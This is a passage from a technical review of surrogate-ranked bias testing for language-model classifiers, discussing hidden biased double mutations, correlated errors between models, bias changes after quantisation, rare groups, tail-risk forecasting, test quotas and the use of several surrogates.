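| Llama 2 | 12.64% | 16.99% | 21 |
| Legal-BERT | 14.11% | 38.46% | 54 |
| BERT | 14.22% | 8.36% | 12 |
| DeBERTa | 13.69% | 12.45% | 17 |
| RoBERTa | 15.57% | 6.64% | 10 |
| FinMA | 3.23% | 4.05% | 1 |
| FinGPT | 5.97% | 31.29% | 19 |
| FinBERT | 0.75% | 30.34% | 2 |
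| DistilRoBERTa | 0.75% | 29.95% | 2 |

Legal-BERT and RoBERTa changed their outputs about equally often, but hidden cases were five times as common in Legal-BERT. The overall bias rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much a ranking based on single changes would miss. Such a ranking would miss about 2,300 biased pairs for FinGPT and about 160 for FinMA.

A low hidden share can also mean that a model is unstable. GPT-3.5 changed its output about nine times in ten on EU legislation, and only 0.49% of its biased double changes there were hidden, because the single changes usually altered the output too. Its labels were far more stable on film reviews, where the hidden share was 28%. HInter may undercount hidden cases, because it counts a case only if both single mutants pass the grammar check.

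Testing only double changes would also miss some bias. About 17% of the biased single changes that Souani and colleagues found had no matching biased double change.

A surrogate that scores every double change directly, as in the experiment by Hadj Kacem and colleagues, avoids this problem. A tester without a surrogate can record the target's class probabilities on the single changes instead of only its labels. The tester can then add the shifts from two single changes to predict the probabilities for the double change, and first run the double changes expected to change the label. With ten replacements for each of two attributes, 21 calls (one for the original input and 20 for the single changes) would give predictions for 100 double changes. Only double changes whose effect differs from the sum of the two shifts would remain hard to predict.

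### Bias that the surrogate does not share

Ranking also fails when the surrogate and the target react to different inputs. Research on correlated errors gives a rough idea of how often this might happen, but most of it concerns wrong answers, not bias.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But these figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often an input that makes one model fail also makes the other fail, which a tester needs to know to choose a surrogate.

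*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on the same question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the best model was right on 90.5%. So for about five in six of the questions the best model got wrong, at least one other model was right.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail on this share of inputs:

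p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

They used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related.

If label changes in bias tests were correlated to the same degree, a surrogate would miss many of the target's biased pairs. When both models change their labels on 4% of pairs, the surrogate also changes its label on 29% of the target's biased pairs at a correlation of 0.26, and on 42% at 0.39. A surrogate that changes its label on only 0.75% of pairs, like DistilRoBERTa, could match at most 19% of the target's biased pairs. Ranking pairs by the size of the surrogate's shifts can find more of them.

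*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of this correlation probably arises because an unexpected outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Bias tests don't depend on unexpected outcomes, so the lower correlations are probably a better guide for bias testing.

There is also direct evidence that models differ in what triggers their bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared eleven models. The average effect of gender was 1.3 times that of race in DeepSeek (0.247 and 0.193) and six times that of race in Llama 4 Maverick (0.043 and 0.007). FinMA and FinGPT differed even more, and a ranking that worked for one did worse than random order for the other.

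### Bias that moves when the model changes

Old rankings can lose their value when a company updates or compresses a model. Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that quantisation can change bias unpredictably.

One of their tests asks for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people from 135 combinations of age, gender and race. Its score is the average gap between the highest and lowest probability of a "yes". Another test measures how often a model agrees with stereotypes. A 4-bit quantisation method called AWQ changed the results as follows:

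| Model | Decision gap, before | Decision gap, after | Agreement with stereotypes, before | Agreement with stereotypes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 22% | 18% |
| Mistral | 0.10 | 0.21 | 21% | 94% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 10% | 0% |

The same method more than doubled the decision gap in two models and hardly changed it in the third. It also made Mistral's outputs agree with nearly every stereotype, while LLaMA 3.1's outputs no longer agreed with any. A tester could not have predicted the effect on one model from the effect on another.

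Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed ten models in five ways each and ran them on 13 sets of bias tests. On two tests with fixed answer options, 13% to 14% of the answers changed even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The figure reached 21% on a test of longer conversations, but it is less certain because another model graded those conversations and overcounted changes on some of the datasets.

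Across the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers fell for some groups, such as short people (by 10.3%), and rose for others, such as men (by 7%). The wider range that Hua and colleagues emphasise, from −14.1% to +18.6%, combines results from two models.

Uncertain answers, meaning those with high entropy, changed 10% to 20% of the time after compression, while confident ones usually changed less than 2%. This could quickly make a stored list of biased pairs outdated. Suppose 400 of 10,000 pairs reveal bias, and each answer has two possible labels. If compression independently changes 15% of the answers in those 400 pairs and 1% of the answers in the rest, about 298 of the old cases remain and 190 new ones appear. The stored list then covers only 61% of the current cases. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because a model's answers to two nearly identical texts will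 often change together.

After compressing a model, a tester should therefore rerun the pairs with the smallest margins as well as a random sample. The risk is lower with 8-bit compression, which significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias measures, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

The tester should also run the version of the model that users will receive. Hadj Kacem and colleagues list a quantisation library among their tools, so their results for FinMA and FinGPT may come from compressed versions of those models.

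Ordinary updates may have similar effects. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that bias could worsen in new releases because companies often train them on older models' outputs, but it does not measure whether this happens.

### Groups that are rare in the pool

Srinivasan and Abdel warn that tests may include too few examples of rare combinations, such as elderly nonbinary immigrants with low incomes. A ranking can make this worse if the surrogate barely reacts to the words that describe a group.

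For example, 100 of 10,000 pairs might mention such a group, and ten of those might reveal bias. Testing a random fifth of the pool would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If a ranking puts only five of the group's 100 pairs in its top fifth, and those five are no more likely than the others to reveal bias, testing the top fifth would have a 42% chance. The ranked test would then be worse than the random one for this group, even if it found far more bias overall.

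### Forecasting very rare cases

Some bias may be so rare that even a large random sample contains no examples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer, even if it normally gave a safe one. They then used the highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries.

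Let p be the probability threshold that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −log(−log p) increases linearly with log n, and it fits this line to the ten highest values in the sample.

In a bias test with two labels, p could be the probability that the model gives the mutant a different label from the original. With greedy decoding, the label changes once this exceeds 50%. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random pairs and sees no label changes, but one pair in 100 has a p above 5% and one in 1,000 has a p above 15%. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by about 0.63, which leads to this forecast:

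| One pair in | Has a p above | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 1.20 |
| 100,000 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 160,000 | 50% | 0.69 |

The tester would expect about one label change in 160,000 pairs. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, forecasts for specific harmful outputs were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. That is precise enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not a p of 10% from a p of 50%, and that difference decides whether a label changes.

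To apply the method to bias, a tester would need class probabilities and a random sample from the same source as the texts of interest. The top of a ranked list would not be a suitable sample, because the forecast assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The sample should include only one mutant per original, because otherwise a single borderline text could supply all ten values that determine the line. The tester would also need to make the same forecast for neutral edits as a control.

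Even then, the forecast could miss a rare group. If one pair in 10,000 mentions the group, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none of its pairs, and near misses in other groups may be unrelated to bias against this one. At a bias rate of 4%, forecasting is unnecessary, because 500 random pairs would contain about 20 cases of bias.

Later methods need fewer samples but are harder to apply to pairs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly.

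A tester with access to the model's internals could use the method to compare the chances of an unfavourable answer to the two texts in a pair. But Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a difference between the two chances would not be enough to show bias.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method closer to a prioritised bias test. The method predicts which inputs are likely to cause errors, samples them more often and weights the results to correct the estimated error rate. For error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate. In a bias test, the method would have to predict which attributes and types of text lead to label changes, and still give every pair some chance of being selected.

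Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in steps. Their program keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts with more extreme responses, and repeats this until it reaches a set threshold. If it keeps the top 10% three times and 20% of the final sample passes the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

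The size of the demographic shift could measure how extreme a pair is. But Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts as strings of tokens from a surrogate's embeddings, not as ordinary texts, and their estimates depend on which surrogate the tester uses. They therefore advise against using these estimates to judge how often something happens in actual use.

### Systems in use

Developers need test inputs that resemble actual use to estimate how often users of a deployed system encounter bias that a ranked test missed. A ranked test of a research pool does not provide that estimate. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, but becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare. It does not rank inputs to search for bias. Hadj Kacem and colleagues and Giramata and colleagues tested ranking in research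 studies, not before a product release, so their results do not show how well a ranked bias test would work as a pre-release check.

Bias can be especially harmful when many models share it. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This shows how similar models can exclude the same people repeatedly, though it does not measure bias, because some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job.

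Ranking by a surrogate model is best at finding bias that the surrogate and the target share, so the cases it misses are more likely to be specific to the target. This counts in the method's favour because such cases may do less harm across a whole market, but they can still harm people who depend on that one system.

### Comparing a ranked test with a random one

Testing a random fifth of the pool would miss about 4,000 of the 5,000 biased pairs, three times as many as testing the top-ranked fifth. This is a good reason to rank if the aim is to collect as many cases as possible.

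That argument is weaker when an organisation wants to know whether its model treats a particular group fairly. In the disability example, a random test would find about 100 of the 500 cases and the ranked test only 50. Reserving some tests for random pairs would show that the ranking had missed cases, but would find few of them. The tester would find about seven in 500 random pairs from the lower part of the list.

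### Quotas for groups

A quota sets a minimum number of tests for each group. Suppose that 5,000 of 125,000 pairs concern disability, and that the ranking puts 500 of them among the 25,000 pairs it selects. The tester can replace some of the other selected pairs with more disability pairs. If the biased pairs are evenly spread within each category, the results are:

| Disability pairs tested | Disability cases found | Other cases found | Total |
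|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (ranking alone) | 50 | 3,600 | 3,650 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3,527 | 3,627 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 3,306 | 3,556 |
| 5,000 (all) | 500 | 2,939 | 3,439 |

Testing every disability pair would raise recall for that group from 10% to 100% while reducing the total number of cases found by only 6%. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the tester would drop the lowest-ranked of the other pairs first.

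Quotas require many tests when there are many groups. In the rare group with 100 pairs, ten of them biased, the tester would have to run 25 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one biased pair. Doing the same for each of the 738 combinations that Rahul and colleagues tested would take 18,450 tests, about three-quarters of the 25,000 in the example. Setting quotas only for single attributes and a few combinations of particular concern would take fewer tests. Quotas also guarantee tests only for the groups that the tester thought to list.

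### Using several surrogates

Adding another small surrogate costs little, but the benefit depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the first one. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. At a correlation of 0.39, nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes and five are worth about two. However many models the panel includes, the total stays below 2.6.

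A tester can use the surrogates' rankings without combining them by voting, though. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model, even though at least one model was almost always right. Someone who wants legal advice cannot tell which model is right, but a tester can check any pair that a surrogate ranks highly by running the target on it and seeing whether the label changes. Taking pairs from the top of each surrogate's list in turn should therefore find more unusual cases than averaging the scores.

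Even so, a second surrogate may be no better than testing more pairs from the first one's list. If each surrogate's top fifth leaves out 27% of the target's biased pairs, the formula used by Gorbett and colleagues implies that both miss 7% if their misses are independent, and 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.26. Testing both lists could take up to 40% of the pairs, and at that budget DistilRoBERTa's ranking alone missed only 10% of FinMA's cases. The second surrogate is more useful if the lists overlap enough to keep the number of tests well below 40% of the pairs, or if it responds to a kind of bias that the first one does not.

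Choosing a surrogate from another model family does not guarantee this. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. They also trained a detector to find these shared errors, which had an AUC of 0.82 on data similar to its training data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A similar tool for finding missed bias would probably need retraining for each new type of text.

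A tester can choose a second surrogate by running the target on a few hundred random pairs and checking which candidate gives high scores to the biased pairs that the first surrogate ranked low. At a bias rate of 4%, 500 random pairs would include only about five biased pairs outside the first surrogate's top fifth, so the tester may need several thousand pairs to choose between similar candidates. The choice matters because the three classifiers that Hadj Kacem and colleagues tried were so alike that adding one to another would probably have gained very little.
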